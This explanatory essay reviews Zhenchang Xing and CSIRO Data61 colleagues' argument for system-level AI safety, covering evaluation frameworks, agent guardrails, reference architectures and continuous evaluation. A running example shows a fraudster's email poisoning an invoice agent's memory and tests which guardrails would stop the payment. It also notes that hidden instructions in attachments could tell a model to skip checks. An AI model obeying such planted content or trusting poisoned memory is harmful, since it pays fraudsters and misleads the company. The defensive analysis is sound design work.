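# Zhenchang Xing's case for addressing AI safety at the level of the whole system

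## What Xing and the Data61 co-authors claim

Zhenchang Xing is a software engineering researcher at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Since 2022, Xing and colleagues there have argued that the safety of an AI system depends on the surrounding software, the tools the model can access, the people who operate the system and the checks that continue once it is in use, as well as on the model itself. They treat training a model to behave well and testing whether it does as parts of a larger engineering problem.

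Xing is a Senior Principal Research Scientist at CSIRO and science leader of its software engineering for AI team, according to CSIRO's staff profile. The team is one of five in a group of about forty researchers led by Qinghua Lu, according to *Software Systems Research Group* (CSIRO's Data61, 2025), and Lu is the first author of several of the papers discussed here. Xing came to the subject from software analytics, which the Australian National University's page *Zhenchang Xing* describes as mining code, developers' behaviour and online programming discussions for information that helps people write better software. Xing moved to Data61 in March 2022, according to the CV on another page titled *Zhenchang Xing*, from the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Advanced Study (TUM-IAS), where Xing holds a fellowship.

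The position described here is the group's, and of the statements discussed below, only a 2023 keynote is Xing's alone. The dblp publication record, *Zhenchang Xing*, lists Xing fourth of four authors on the group's 2024 evaluation framework and fourth again on its reference architectures, which are reusable design templates for AI systems.

### Models, systems and alignment

Foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. An agent is a system in which such a model plans and carries out steps towards a goal, often using tools, for instance to search a database or run code. Alignment means training or adjusting a model so that its own behaviour matches what its developers or users intend.

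In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common alignment method, developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. People then compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and AI judgements replace many of the human comparisons. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), a proposal for controlling the actions of business software agents, notes that both methods mainly address the model's behaviour and outputs. Neither governs what happens when other software carries out an action the model has proposed.

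The rest of the system has to do that job. The model level covers only the trained model, while the system level also includes the software, tools, users, operators and setting around it. A guardrail is a mechanism that checks, changes or blocks the inputs or outputs of a model or one of its tools. For example, a rule that stops any payment above a fixed limit is a system-level guardrail, and it works the same way whichever model generated the payment request.

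### The 2024 evaluation framework

*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu, Zhu and Xing, first posted in April 2024) begins by distinguishing three communities. AI researchers focus on aligning and evaluating models, software engineers on the quality of whole systems, and people in governance on risks and effects on individuals and society. The three use words such as "evaluation", "testing" and "assessment" differently, which Xing and his co-authors see as an obstacle to any common approach. In machine learning, "model testing" means trying a trained model on data kept back from its training. A software engineer told that a product has passed its tests may assume that somebody ran the whole product.

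Much of the framework therefore defines terms. Evaluation is the umbrella term for checks made with or without running the software, while testing always involves running it. Verification means checking whether a model or system meets its specified requirements. Validation means checking whether it meets its users' intended uses and expectations, so a system that correctly implements a bad specification would pass verification but fail validation. Xia and colleagues also distinguish a model's accuracy from a system's correctness. For example, a translation model may translate a text accurately while the software around it malfunctions.

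Their case for looking beyond the model rests on an example from automated parking. Evaluating the model that recognises objects does not by itself ensure that the car is safe, because the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. The example shows that a good component does not guarantee a good whole, which few engineers would dispute, but it leaves open how often AI systems fail for reasons outside the model. The analogy may also slightly overstate the importance of the rest of the system. Object recognition is one function among several in a car, whereas an agent's language model often does the planning as well, and so accounts for more of what the system does.

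Xia and colleagues also discuss "environmental affordances", which apply more directly to language models. These are features of the setting, such as access to external tools and guardrails, that change what a model can do in practice and vary from one deployment to the next. A result from testing the bare model may not hold once somebody connects that model to a company's email.

The framework accordingly splits evaluation into two levels. At the component level, evaluators test the non-AI parts, such as user interfaces, with ordinary unit tests (tests of one piece of code at a time). They check data for quality, bias and privacy, and models for accuracy and attributes such as robustness, security and fairness. General-purpose models also need a capability evaluation, which looks for unplanned abilities, including dangerous ones. Evaluators assess guardrails separately, as components in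 their own right. At the system level, they test the assembled product and consider qualities that a model alone does not have, such as usability and maintainability. For general-purpose systems, they also examine how tools, guardrails and user interactions make the system's capabilities differ from the model's.

The passage on guardrails contains the framework's most contestable sentence. Xia and colleagues use the word broadly enough to include safeguards that developers train into the model, and they stress the importance of guardrails outside the model over those inside it. They give no argument for the ranking. They propose to judge guardrails by four attributes:

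- generalisability, or whether a guardrail stays effective across different models, systems and contexts;
- customisability, or whether a deployer can adapt it to local needs, as when a car warns a driver whose hands are off the wheel in one region and slows down in another;
- interpretability, or whether human users can understand it;
- alignment with safety, ethical and regulatory standards.

All four attributes are desirable, but the authors say they are turning from the effectiveness of guardrails to their inherent characteristics. A guardrail can generalise only if it works somewhere, and none of the other attributes measures how much harm it prevents. A filter could be adaptable, easy to understand and compliant with every standard, and still miss most attacks.

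Xia and colleagues then map evaluations onto the stages of development and the organisations and people involved, adapting a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Producers design, develop, test and supply models and components. Providers offer products and services that use AI, and partners supply help such as system integration, data or auditing. Deployers make a system or its outputs available to users. The map also includes the users and the "affected entities", who may never touch the system but bear the consequences of its decisions. It is meant to support accountability along the supply chain. Xia and colleagues argue that producers' internal evaluations tend to leave out deployers and others, so serious safety problems can go unnoticed until they reach end users. The division also follows from the point about affordances, because a producer can run a public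 benchmark before anyone has decided where to use the model, but the effects of a particular set of tools and users appear only in a specific deployment.

Xing and the Data61 co-authors call the integration of AI and non-AI components critical but put it outside the paper's scope, explaining that their taxonomy contrasts models with systems. They say system-level evaluation should analyse how components interact, but offer little on how to do this beyond testing the assembled system. The paper sets out what ought to be evaluated, but it leaves a fully integrated evaluation framework to later work and reports no trial of the taxonomy on a real product.

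### Where the contrast comes from

The distinction between model and system grew out of an earlier one between algorithm and system in work on responsible AI, which means building and using AI to benefit people and society while limiting harm. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) objected in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, a collection of reusable solutions first posted in September 2022, that researchers had focused mostly on algorithms. They said this work mainly covered principles that are easy to express mathematically, such as fairness and privacy, while ethical problems can arise at any step of development and in any component. Xing is not among the catalogue's six authors.

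However, *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), with Xing as the last of five authors, had already drawn the same contrast six months before the catalogue, and it made the complaint about algorithms in nearly the same terms. The roadmap is dated March 2022, the month Xing started at Data61, so Xing probably joined a line of argument that the group had already begun.

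The roadmap also contains a better argument than the parking example. When engineers combine AI components with ordinary software, the combination may behave in ways that neither part would alone. A model's decisions can change how the other components behave, a feedback component can record the effects, and the newly collected data can be used to retrain the model. Inspecting each part separately could miss a fault that arises only in this loop. Lu and colleagues therefore want ethics considered across the AI components, the non-AI components and the connections between them, though the 2024 framework leaves the connections aside.

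The roadmap is also more concrete about what a designer can do without changing the model. The system can make fewer decisions automatically and ask a person to approve its suggestions. Its operators can limit the size of any consequence by releasing a new version to a small group first, or prepare a way to undo an action. The design patterns include a kill switch, a guard that activates the AI component only under predefined conditions, and a fallback that returns the system to its state before a decision. Lu and colleagues also record drawbacks. For example, switching the AI off leaves users dependent on the quality of whatever non-AI component takes over.

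Between 2022 and 2024 the target of the criticism changed from fairness algorithms to alignment. A fairness algorithm needs a mathematical definition of fairness, so the early objection that such methods cover only a few principles is fair. Human feedback needs no such definition, because annotators can prefer the more honest or more considerate answer without writing a formula for either quality. The objection about narrow coverage therefore has less force against alignment. The objection about the loop between components still applies, because training a model doesn't fix a fault in the software that acts on the model's output.

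### Xing's doubts about testing, and a later answer

In May 2023 Xing gave a keynote, *Testing Generative Large Language Model*, at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, in Melbourne. In the abstract, Xing (2023) begins by observing that every prompt in effect creates a customised version of a language model, with different abilities and outputs from other versions. This makes it unclear whether testers can examine the model itself or only the version that a given prompt has produced. Xing compares the difficulty to Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment from quantum physics, because measuring may alter what the tester wants to measure.

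Xing asks whether established techniques will still work for open-ended models. Metamorphic testing, for instance, changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. This and related methods work for models with a specific task, such as sorting items into categories. In the abstract, Xing promises thoughts "(or even confusion)" on these questions and warns that the proposed actions are likely to be wrong.

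Xing does not conclude in the abstract that evaluators should test the product instead. If testers can reach only prompted versions, a clean result on one version is weak evidence about the version inside a product, which seems to favor evaluating the product itself. But evaluating the whole system would face the same difficulty, since a deployed assistant receives new prompts all day.

The most recent paper Xing co-wrote that directly addresses the question appears to be *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, August 2025), on which he is seventh of eleven authors. It divides an application built on a language model into three layers. The outer shell holds interfaces, tool calls and other conventional code, and ordinary software tests still work on it. The middle layer assembles prompts and manages context, and it needs tests that compare meanings because two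 differently worded outputs may both be right. The central layer is the model with its built-in safety mechanisms, which needs a different, statistical kind of evaluation.

Ma and colleagues partly fill the gap left in 2024 by proposing tests for errors that pass between layers. A formatting error in the shell can lead the middle layer to build a wrong prompt, and the model then produces an abnormal output. A test of any single layer may miss the cause. They recommend validation before release and monitoring during use. They also keep model evaluation as a separate task and call for collaboration between software testing and AI safety research.

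### Three claims of different strength

Readers can take at least three claims from this body of work, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

1. Evaluating a model by itself is not enough to show that a system is safe.
2. Controls outside the model reduce harm.
3. Controls outside the model matter more than alignment.

The Data61 authors openly and repeatedly say that model evaluation is insufficient, and they give arguments for this claim. It is also the easiest of the three claims to support, since one example of a system that fails even though its model works as intended is enough.

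The papers mostly assume that outside controls reduce harm. Xia and colleagues call guardrails crucial to maintaining safety but do not examine how effective they are. The roadmap lists increased safety among the benefits of several patterns without measuring it. The claim also doesn't follow from model evaluation being insufficient, because an evaluator might find a fault in a system that no available guardrail can repair. Testing the claim requires running the same system with and without the control and counting the failures, including the legitimate requests that the control blocks.

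The claim that outside controls are better than alignment has the least support in the texts. It rests on one sentence, in which Xia and colleagues rank guardrails outside the model above those built in during training. Even that sentence compares two kinds of guardrail, and it may mean only that evaluators should pay more attention to the outside kind. Xia and colleagues also call models crucial, and Ma and colleagues treat the model as a layer that needs its own methods. Defending the stronger claim would require experiments that vary the model's training and the surrounding controls separately, under the same attacks, and the papers discussed here contain none.

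## Design studies: agent architectures checked against existing systems

The Data61 group has published several designs that turn its position on AI safety into components a developer could build. Xing led one of them, Prompt Sapper, a tool for building AI applications without writing code.

### Prompt Sapper and traceable errors

When a language model is given a complicated job in one long prompt and the result is wrong, it may be hard to tell which part of the prompt failed. In *Prompt Sapper*, Xing, Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed splitting the job into an "AI chain" of units they call workers. Each worker has a single task, usually with its own prompt, and passes its output to the next. A worker can also run ordinary code or a specialised AI model where that is cheaper or more precise.

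A quiz maker, for example, might have separate workers for writing a maths question, writing the answer options and marking the correct option. If the quiz marks the wrong option, the developer can read each worker's output, see that the question and options are sound, and rewrite only the prompt for marking the answer.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in a companion paper also called *Prompt Sapper*, borrowed three levels of testing from conventional software: tests of each worker, of workers that exchange data, and of the whole chain. In the tool's debugging mode, the chain pauses after every worker so that the developer can inspect the output, change the prompt and run that worker again. Cheng and colleagues admit that prompt testing is still subjective and unsystematic. They also repeat the worry from Xing's keynote that testers may only ever be able to test prompted versions of a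 model. When a supplier updates the underlying model, a worker that passed its tests may start to fail even if its prompt hasn't changed.

The main user study of Prompt Sapper had 18 participants aged 18 to 25, ten of whom had a year or less of programming experience. Each participant built small applications with three tools: Python, Prompt Sapper's visual editor, and the full version of Prompt Sapper, which adds AI assistants for planning the chain. The researchers varied the order of the tools. In one set of tasks, participants built a question-answering program, gave it a separate prompt for questions about code, let it keep answering questions, and then had a different model summarise the conversation.

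Participants took an average of 1,689 seconds with the full version of Prompt Sapper, about 29 per cent less than the 2,366 seconds with Python (p = 0.0004). The number of correctly completed tasks did not differ significantly (p = 0.59). Prompt Sapper scored higher than Python on all nine usability measures, but only two of the differences were significant. Adding the planning assistants to the visual editor did not significantly reduce the time taken. In a separate study, 12 participants rated those assistants. Of the 24 chains the assistants drafted, 18 ran without changes and the other six needed small corrections to their prompts.

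Neither study measured safety or tested whether chains make errors easier to trace. Testing that would have meant planting faults and timing people as they looked for them, preferably comparing chains with one long prompt. Xing and colleagues left responsible AI to later work, in which they planned to add risk assessment and records of where components come from.

### A reference architecture for agents

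In Prompt Sapper, a person can inspect and edit the sequence of workers before running it, but an agent plans its own steps, so its developer has no fixed sequence to test before release. *Building the Future of Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a reference architecture for such agents. Xing is the fourth of its six authors. The team derived the architecture from a systematic literature review, which covered 57 studies in the revised version of April 2024, and from their own projects, including an agent for scientific discovery.

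For example, a company might give an agent the goal of paying its suppliers' invoices on time, and access to the company's email and a payment tool. The agent's short-term memory is whatever fits in the model's context window (the text the model can take in at once), such as the goal and the current email. Long-term memory holds past invoices and suppliers' bank details, and the agent must copy an item into the context window before the model can use it. The planner breaks the goal into steps, either as a single sequence or with alternatives at each step. The agent itself, another model or a person can criticise the plan. The execution engine then carries out the plan by calling tools or passing work to other agents.

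Lu and colleagues surround this core with responsible AI components. They place guardrails at five points: input, output, retrieval (when the agent fetches stored or outside information), execution and intermediate steps. A continuous risk assessor monitors risk measures while the agent runs and can change or reject a request. A black box recorder stores each component's inputs, outputs and intermediate data. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, records supply chain details for outside models, tools and agents, and the agent can refuse to use any with a doubtful origin.

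### Following a fraudulent invoice

Suppose a fraudster takes over the mailbox of the company's packaging supplier and writes that the supplier has changed banks. The agent stores the new account number in long-term memory. Two weeks later the fraudster sends an invoice for $9,400, close to the supplier's usual bill, payable to the new account.

The input guardrail could catch a forged sender address or hidden instructions in the attachment for the model to skip its checks. This email has neither, because it comes from the real mailbox and looks like an ordinary invoice. If the designer had applied the guardrail only to users' prompts, it would examine the harmless request to pay the week's invoices but not the email.

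A risk assessor might detect that the account is new, but if it measures only the size and frequency of payments, the invoice looks normal.

When the agent looks up the supplier's bank details, a retrieval guardrail could require it to use the finance department's supplier file instead of its own memory. A guardrail that checks only for relevance or private data would let the false account number through. The number now looks more trustworthy than it did in the email because it comes from the company's own records.

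The guardrail on intermediate steps checks the plan, which is to match the invoice to an order, compare the account number with the stored one, and pay. It could flag that nobody has phoned the supplier, or it could approve the plan because each step is reasonable and the numbers match. Using another language model as the checker may not help much, since that model could also treat the forged notice as genuine.

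The execution guardrail is the last check before the payment goes out. A rule that blocks payments to any account a person has not approved would stop this one, however convincing the emails were, unless the agent had permission to edit the list of approved accounts. A $10,000 limit would not stop it because the invoice is below that amount.

An output guardrail could remove the account number from the agent's final message to the user. But by then the agent has already sent the payment, and its statement that it paid the supplier $9,400 matches every record it has.

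The black box recorder cannot stop the payment either. If it logged changes to memory, it can help investigators find the email that changed the account number and decide who was responsible. The AIBOM could reveal a payment tool from an untrustworthy source, but this fraud uses a genuine one.

Several of the checks may rely on the same supplier record, so together they may protect less than their number suggests. Two checks that each miss one fraud in ten will let one in a hundred through if they fail independently, but one in ten if they miss the same cases because both consult the corrupted record. A designer using the architecture would therefore need to find out which checks share information as well as decide where to put them.

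The architecture also relies partly on alignment. Lu and colleagues' 2023 account of guardrails includes "prompt refusal", which involves training the foundation model to reject harmful tasks.

### Mapping the architecture to MetaGPT and HuggingGPT

Lu and colleagues checked their architecture by comparing it with two existing agent systems. MetaGPT gives several agents different roles, such as engineer, so that they can develop software together. HuggingGPT uses a language model to select and run other AI models from Hugging Face, an online collection. The researchers used papers and documentation to match the parts of each system to components in the template. Their results for the responsible AI components are below.

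| Component | MetaGPT | HuggingGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Constraints on each role | None identified |
| Black box recorder | None identified | Workflow logs and chat history |
| Explainer | Displays thoughts and outputs | Summarises the logs for the user |
| Continuous risk assessor | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison |
| AIBOM | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison |

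MetaGPT lacked a black box recorder, and HuggingGPT lacked guardrails. MetaGPT's guardrails are probably instructions to the model about its role, which are weaker than separate software that can block an action. The comparison gives no evidence that either system had a risk assessor or a supply record.

Lu and colleagues call the architecture "complete and usable" because both systems could be mapped onto it. The mapping shows that the architecture can represent the main parts of two real agents. The test was lenient, though, because they had already cited HuggingGPT as an example of two of the architecture's planning patterns, and they used the mapping to refine the architecture.

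The mapping is much weaker evidence about safety, because an agent can fit the template while lacking its safeguards. HuggingGPT passed the check without any guardrails. The invoice agent would also fit the template even if it paid every fraudulent invoice it received. Testing whether the components make an agent safer requires comparing agents with and without them, as later experiments did with guardrails. The mapping also gives designers little help in choosing between patterns, a problem the group addressed in a later decision model with 74 options.

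### When models absorb the components around them

The agent architecture treats planning, memory and guardrails as separate parts, but the group doubted that they would stay separate. *Towards Responsible AI in the Era of Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), with Xing as fourth of five authors, argued that foundation models would gradually take over the jobs of the components around them. The December 2023 version predicted that in five years, or about 2028, one foundation model would coordinate fewer specialised AI models and many non-AI components. In ten years, a system might consist of a few foundation models chained together with little else around them, or of one very large model.

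They cite Tesla's work on a model that produces driving decisions directly from driving data as a step towards the single large model. If such a model replaced the rest of the driving software, there would no longer be a separate model for recognising objects, so the parking example in the 2024 evaluation framework would be much less convincing.

Lu and colleagues expect models to absorb most components in every layer of their architecture, including the operation layer, which contains the guardrails and the risk assessor. They write that a single large model would need no external components, but then list continuous risk assessment among the non-AI components it might have, so it is unclear what would remain outside the model. The forecast is a serious problem for the system-level position because a guardrail inside the model may fail for the same reasons as the model itself, which would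 make its reliability largely a question of alignment.

Lu and colleagues take their remedy from conventional software engineering. In the microkernel pattern, developers divide small responsibilities among separate components around a minimal core, so they can remove a component when the model takes over its job. An adapter translates between the old interface and the new one, for instance by turning structured data into text for a language model. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that many small components need more communication and can make a system harder to understand. The remedy should make the system easier to update, but it does not determine which safeguards should stay outside the model even when the model could do their work.

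The group also evaluated this architecture by mapping it to an existing system, its own chatbot for questions about AI risk. The chatbot had a recorder and a human expert who could correct its answers, but the group was still building the AIBOM registry.

*A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, with Xing as fourth of five authors) describes how one job moved between parts of a system. It divides applications into a model layer, an inference layer and an application layer. The inference layer is the software that uses the model's probabilities to choose each token (a word or piece of a word). The application layer contains the prompts, tools and surrounding workflow.

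Developers needed language models to produce structured data, such as JSON, that other programs can read. They first did this in the application layer, with prompts that described the format and code that tried to repair bad outputs. In LangChain, a popular toolkit, this code grew from 80 lines to more than a thousand. Developers could also fine-tune the model on examples, at the risk of weakening its other abilities. A better solution was constrained decoding, in which the inference software sets to zero the probability of any token that would break the format. The core of one implementation takes about 200 lines.

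Most of the job thus moved from the application to the inference layer, rather than into the trained model. Vendors of commercial models usually control that layer and give developers only a few settings, so the change also moved control from the developer to the vendor. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to consider whether a vendor will soon provide a feature before building an elaborate substitute. That is sensible for formatting, but riskier for a safeguard that the developer may need to inspect or change. Constrained decoding also guarantees only the form of an output, so a request to pay the fraudster $9,400 can still be valid JSON.

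By late 2025, absorption had gone further. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent design, describes a shift from hand-written logic around the model to models that learn to plan, call tools and manage memory themselves. Moonshot, for example, trained K2 on large numbers of synthetic examples of tool use and with reinforcement learning. In 2026, agent builders appear to have reached the coordination stage that Lu and colleagues forecast for 2028, and begun the absorption they expected to follow.

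The power to act is harder to build into the model. A model can learn when to request a payment, but other software still has to hold the bank credentials and send the money. The execution guardrail on the invoice agent could therefore still work after this change, because it needs only the payment request. The guardrail on intermediate steps is more vulnerable. If planning happens inside the model, this guardrail can inspect only the reasoning the model writes out, which may omit the step that matters.

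### AgentArcEval

*AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by Xing's colleagues but not Xing, proposed a more demanding way to judge an agent's architecture. It adapted the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, an established technique in which the people involved in a project examine how its design would respond to particular situations. The researchers reviewed 119 studies of architecture evaluation and concluded that existing methods need changes to suit agents. An agent may assemble a different sequence of steps and tools for each request, so they regard guardrails as the architect's main means of control.

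Evaluators first clarify the agent's goals, review the rules that apply to it and decide what qualities and guardrails it needs. They then write and rank scenarios, analyse how the architecture would handle them and recommend improvements. Once the agent is in use, they monitor its risks and revise the scenarios.

Each scenario specifies the source of an event, the event itself, the circumstances, the components affected, the desired response and a way to measure success. Lu and colleagues provide eleven general scenarios, each for one quality, such as accuracy, security or safety. In the safety scenario, an event could make the agent act harmfully, and the agent should stop, switch to a safe mode or alert a person. The measures include the percentage of unsafe events avoided. For the invoice agent, the event could be an email with new bank details, and the desired response could be to hold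 payments until somebody has phoned the supplier. The evaluators could measure how many fraudulent invoices the agent stopped and how many genuine ones it delayed.

The case study examined Luna, an assistant for Australian tax professionals made by Empathetic AI, where two of the paper's nine authors work. The evaluators found that the original design had no support for learning from feedback, reusing earlier answers or monitoring the system. They decided to add a memory and a layer that logs every component's inputs and outputs. They also extended guardrails to all components. Previously, a filter removed private information from users' prompts only. The case study improves on the mappings because the method found specific weaknesses and led to changes in the design.

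The percentages in the Luna scenarios, however, are targets, including 95 per cent accuracy, filtering of 99 per cent of sensitive data, and resolution of every contested case within 48 hours. Lu and colleagues report no measurements of Luna against them before or after the redesign. The evaluators and the Luna team also selected only seven of the eleven qualities as directly relevant, and the four they left out included safety and security.

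## Literature reviews and expert surveys: catalogues, metrics and continuing evaluation

Somebody has to check an agent against targets like those set for Luna, and keep checking as its users, tools and underlying model change. Xing and others at Data61 proposed a process for this called evaluation-driven development and operations, or EDDOps. They derived it from a multivocal literature review, a systematic review that covers both academic papers and grey literature such as company reports and tool documentation. The group also built its catalogues of metrics, patterns and design options from literature reviews. Such reviews can establish what researchers and companies recommend, but evidence that the recommendations make a system safer has to come from the reviewed studies.

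### What researchers evaluate, and when

The EDDOps team classified 134 academic sources and 27 grey ones by how they evaluated agents built on language models.

| Evaluation practice | Academic sources (of 134) | Grey sources (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment only | 125 | 12 |
| After deployment only | 3 | 4 |
| Continuously | 6 | 11 |
| Mainly the model | 89 | 4 |
| Mainly the system | 29 | 8 |
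| Model and system together | 16 | 15 |
| Tests that go beyond a fixed set | 3 | 5 |
| Results used to improve the agent | 39 | 22 |
| Automated evaluators only | 118 | 12 |

The team concludes that academic evaluation misses failures that appear only in production, such as changes in the incoming data or misuse of tools. The gap exists partly because researchers who propose benchmarks usually have no deployed product to monitor. Companies do, and some also sell monitoring tools, which gives them a reason to write about monitoring. The counts are therefore better evidence of what each group publishes than of how companies treat their own agents.

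The review's least reliable count is the one most relevant to the system-level position. According to the review, 89 academic studies looked mainly at the model, 29 at the system and 16 at both. But the team reports the same three numbers for a different classification, in which 89 studies relied on aggregate measures such as an overall success rate, 29 examined intermediate steps such as plans, and 16 did both. The two classifications are separate, since a study that reports one success rate for a web-browsing agent, for example, uses an aggregate measure but evaluates a whole system.

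All three numbers are unlikely to match by chance. The passage on aggregate measures also gives figures for the grey literature, but it labels them "model-level" and "system-level", which are terms from the other classification. Perhaps the team counted once and used the result for both classifications. The paper doesn't explain the match, so a reader cannot tell whether the 89 studies concentrated on models or on aggregate scores. The deployment figures don't have this problem.

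### The four steps of EDDOps

The invoice agent and the forged change of bank details can show how the EDDOps process works.

The company begins with an evaluation plan. It turns its goal of paying suppliers on time into situations it can test, adds legal requirements, and looks for weak points in the agent's architecture, such as a memory that accepts bank details from emails. It then ranks the situations by the severity of the possible harm, the sensitivity of the field and how much risk the people affected will tolerate, so a changed account number would rank well above a badly worded payment notice.

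Developers then collect test cases. They start with public benchmarks, but these are unlikely to cover supplier fraud, so they also ask specialists for difficult cases. An accountant might contribute a genuine notice that a supplier has changed banks, which arrives in the same week as a forged one. A language model can write more examples of rare events to supplement real data and the experts' cases.

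The third step is to evaluate the agent, first offline under controlled conditions and then online while it works. Evaluators examine both the final result and intermediate material such as plans, retrieved records and tool outputs. The invoice agent's final report would look correct, but evaluators could see from the retrieved record that the account number came from an email. Automated evaluators handle routine cases and pass uncertain or dangerous ones to a person.

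In the last step, the developers use the results to change the agent. They make slow changes during redevelopment, when they might strengthen a guardrail, or retrain or replace the model. The agent can also adjust itself while running, for instance by trying another tool after a failure. The developers also use the results to update the plan, the test cases and any safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use).

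Self-adjustment is the riskiest part of the process. The EDDOps team gives the example of a user who explains that they meant "quarterly" and not "monthly", after which the agent updates its memory. The agent could also mistake the fraudster's email about a new bank account for a helpful correction and save it. The team warns that too many runtime changes may make an agent unstable, but a single change was enough for the fraud. An agent that rewrites its own memory also differs from the one that passed the offline tests, which is a good reason both to evaluate it online and to restrict what it may rewrite.

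### How the authors and others tried it

To validate the process, the team applied it to an Australian tax assistant, probably Luna, since they had analysed its architecture with AgentArcEval. They chose DeepEval, an open-source testing tool, and gave special weight to relevance, because a question about tax strategy may have several acceptable answers. Tax professionals and representatives of the Australian Taxation Office helped prepare further test data. The tests exposed repeated retrievals and irrelevant citations, which the developers corrected. They also changed the retrieval guardrails to prevent leaks of sensitive or outdated tax information. They used the model through a supplier's interface and could not alter it, so all the improvements were to the surrounding system.

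That shows the process can guide a real project and find faults in it. But the team does not report how often the assistant failed before and after the changes, and its involvement largely ended before deployment. The online part of the process was piloted only in a simulated environment. Under the review's classification, the case study would belong with the 125 sources that evaluated an agent before deployment.

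For its other check, the team compared the process with three published accounts of industry practice, including posts from Cognition and Microsoft, and found that it matched them. The team had already cited two of the three in support of the process, so agreement was to be expected.

EDDOps also has a reference architecture, with one layer for preparing the agent, one for the agent itself and one for monitoring and evaluating it in operation. The team compared this with two of the group's earlier architectures, then checked it against a standard list of software qualities, ISO/IEC 25010. They judged that it addressed every quality, including safety, on the grounds that it contains suitable components. For example, they counted multi-layered guardrails in favour of reliability. This check has the same weakness as the group's mappings to MetaGPT and HuggingGPT.

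Kang and Wang (2026), who are outside the group, take the EDDOps architecture a little further in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*. They observe that it "remains at the level of analytical generalization" and build a working version on Amazon's cloud platform. Their main addition is to the agent registry, a company's catalogue of its agents. In most companies the registry records decisions already made, but Kang and Wang make it enforce them. An agent enters as a draft and can become approved, then published, only if its evaluation scores pass set thresholds. A published agent needs a fresh evaluation every seven days, and if it fails, the registry marks it as deprecated and eventually retires it. Other agents looking for help can find only published ones.

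They tried this with six agents for human resources work, which combined three models with two ways of hosting them. The agents built on Amazon's Nova Pro model scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions, just above the threshold of 0.70, but only 0.22 in longer conversations. The registry blocked their publication. The broader evaluation exposed a weakness that the narrow one had not, as the EDDOps team would predict. Yet all six agents had the same kinds of tools, and the four that used other models were published, so evaluating the whole system probably revealed a fault in the model.

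The trial used 15 single questions, nine longer conversations and invented tool data. Kang and Wang present it as a check of the architecture, not as statistical evidence. They tested the seven-day rule by backdating the agents' evaluation records and simulated the demotion of a published agent. Nobody has yet reported that running the full EDDOps loop on a deployed agent reduced its failures.

### Accountability in eleven questions

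*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023), on which Xing is the last of six authors, aims to make accountability checkable. It divides accountability into three parts. Responsibility settles who answers to whom, so that after a fraudulent payment, for example, the company knows who was supposed to prevent it. Auditability means that evidence exists for others to trace and judge a decision, and redressability means that people who suffer harm can obtain a remedy.

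Xia and colleagues extracted eleven "process metrics" from 40 academic and 24 grey sources, which measure whether an organisation follows a given procedure. They also list resource metrics, for the tools and frameworks that support the procedure, and product metrics, for the documents or other artefacts it produces. Most of the metrics have yes-or-no answers.

The emphasis on procedure comes from a problem that earlier writers on accountability called "many hands". When several organisations contribute to a system, each can blame another. Generative AI increases the number of organisations involved, because one firm may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may offer it through a cloud service. Xia and colleagues also note that firms tend to claim ownership of their models while disclaiming liability for what the models do, and that people may blame the "black box" as though it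 had made a moral choice.

One metric in the catalogue is whether an organisation has clearly allocated roles and responsibilities for the development, procurement, deployment and governance of an AI system. An evaluator at the invoice company might ask for a document naming the people who approved the payment tool, maintain the supplier file and confirm changed bank details. If the document covers each stage, the evaluator can answer yes. According to the catalogue, the people named should also have the necessary knowledge and ethical awareness, so a careful evaluator would look at their training as well.

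Suppose the finance manager has the job of confirming new bank details but receives 200 requests a month and approves them without phoning anyone. The answer is still yes. The metric doesn't measure whether the check works, though it would help after the fraud, since investigators would know whose job the check was and the company could not blame its software.

Xia and colleagues describe their metrics as system-level, in contrast to lists from NIST and the OECD that concentrate on model properties such as accuracy and bias. "System" has a wider meaning here than in the parking example because it includes the organisation, though a well-run organisation can still operate an unsafe agent.

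### Rating 74 design options

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) listed 74 architecture options in *Analysis of Architecture Options for Foundation-Model-Based Agents*, with a matrix that rates the options' effects on a system's qualities. Xing is sixth of the seven authors. For the revised version, the team searched seven digital libraries up to July 2025, retrieved 19,644 records and narrowed them to 66 studies, including 14 preprints. They excluded grey literature and acknowledge that the options may represent academic agents better than commercial ones. They used GPT-4o to help screen the records and did not separately audit a sample of those it helped to exclude.

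The matrix has five ratings, from strongly positive to strongly negative. One of its clearest trade-offs concerns planning. A single-path planner draws up one sequence of steps, while a multi-path planner prepares several routes to the goal and can switch between them. Zhou and colleagues rate the multi-path planner strongly positive for robustness and usability, because it can get round unexpected obstacles, but strongly negative for maintainability, because its behaviour is hard to test and reproduce.

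With a single path, the invoice agent would stop if the supplier file were unavailable, while with several it might look for the account number in its old emails and carry on. Suppliers would get their money sooner with several paths, but testers would have many more sequences to examine, one of which would lead to the fraudster's message. Zhou and colleagues choose the single path in their own worked example, an AI system for auditing company accounts, because auditors must be able to trace every decision.

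The team then surveyed 12 experts, six academics and six industry practitioners. Some of the academics had written studies included in the review. The experts received the manuscript, the diagrams and the matrix, and gave ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated whether the list of options was complete and whether its categories were logically sound and independent of one another. The average scores were 4.63 for completeness and 4.59 for correctness. The matrix averaged 4.17 for how clearly it showed the trade-offs and 4.58 for how useful architects would find it.

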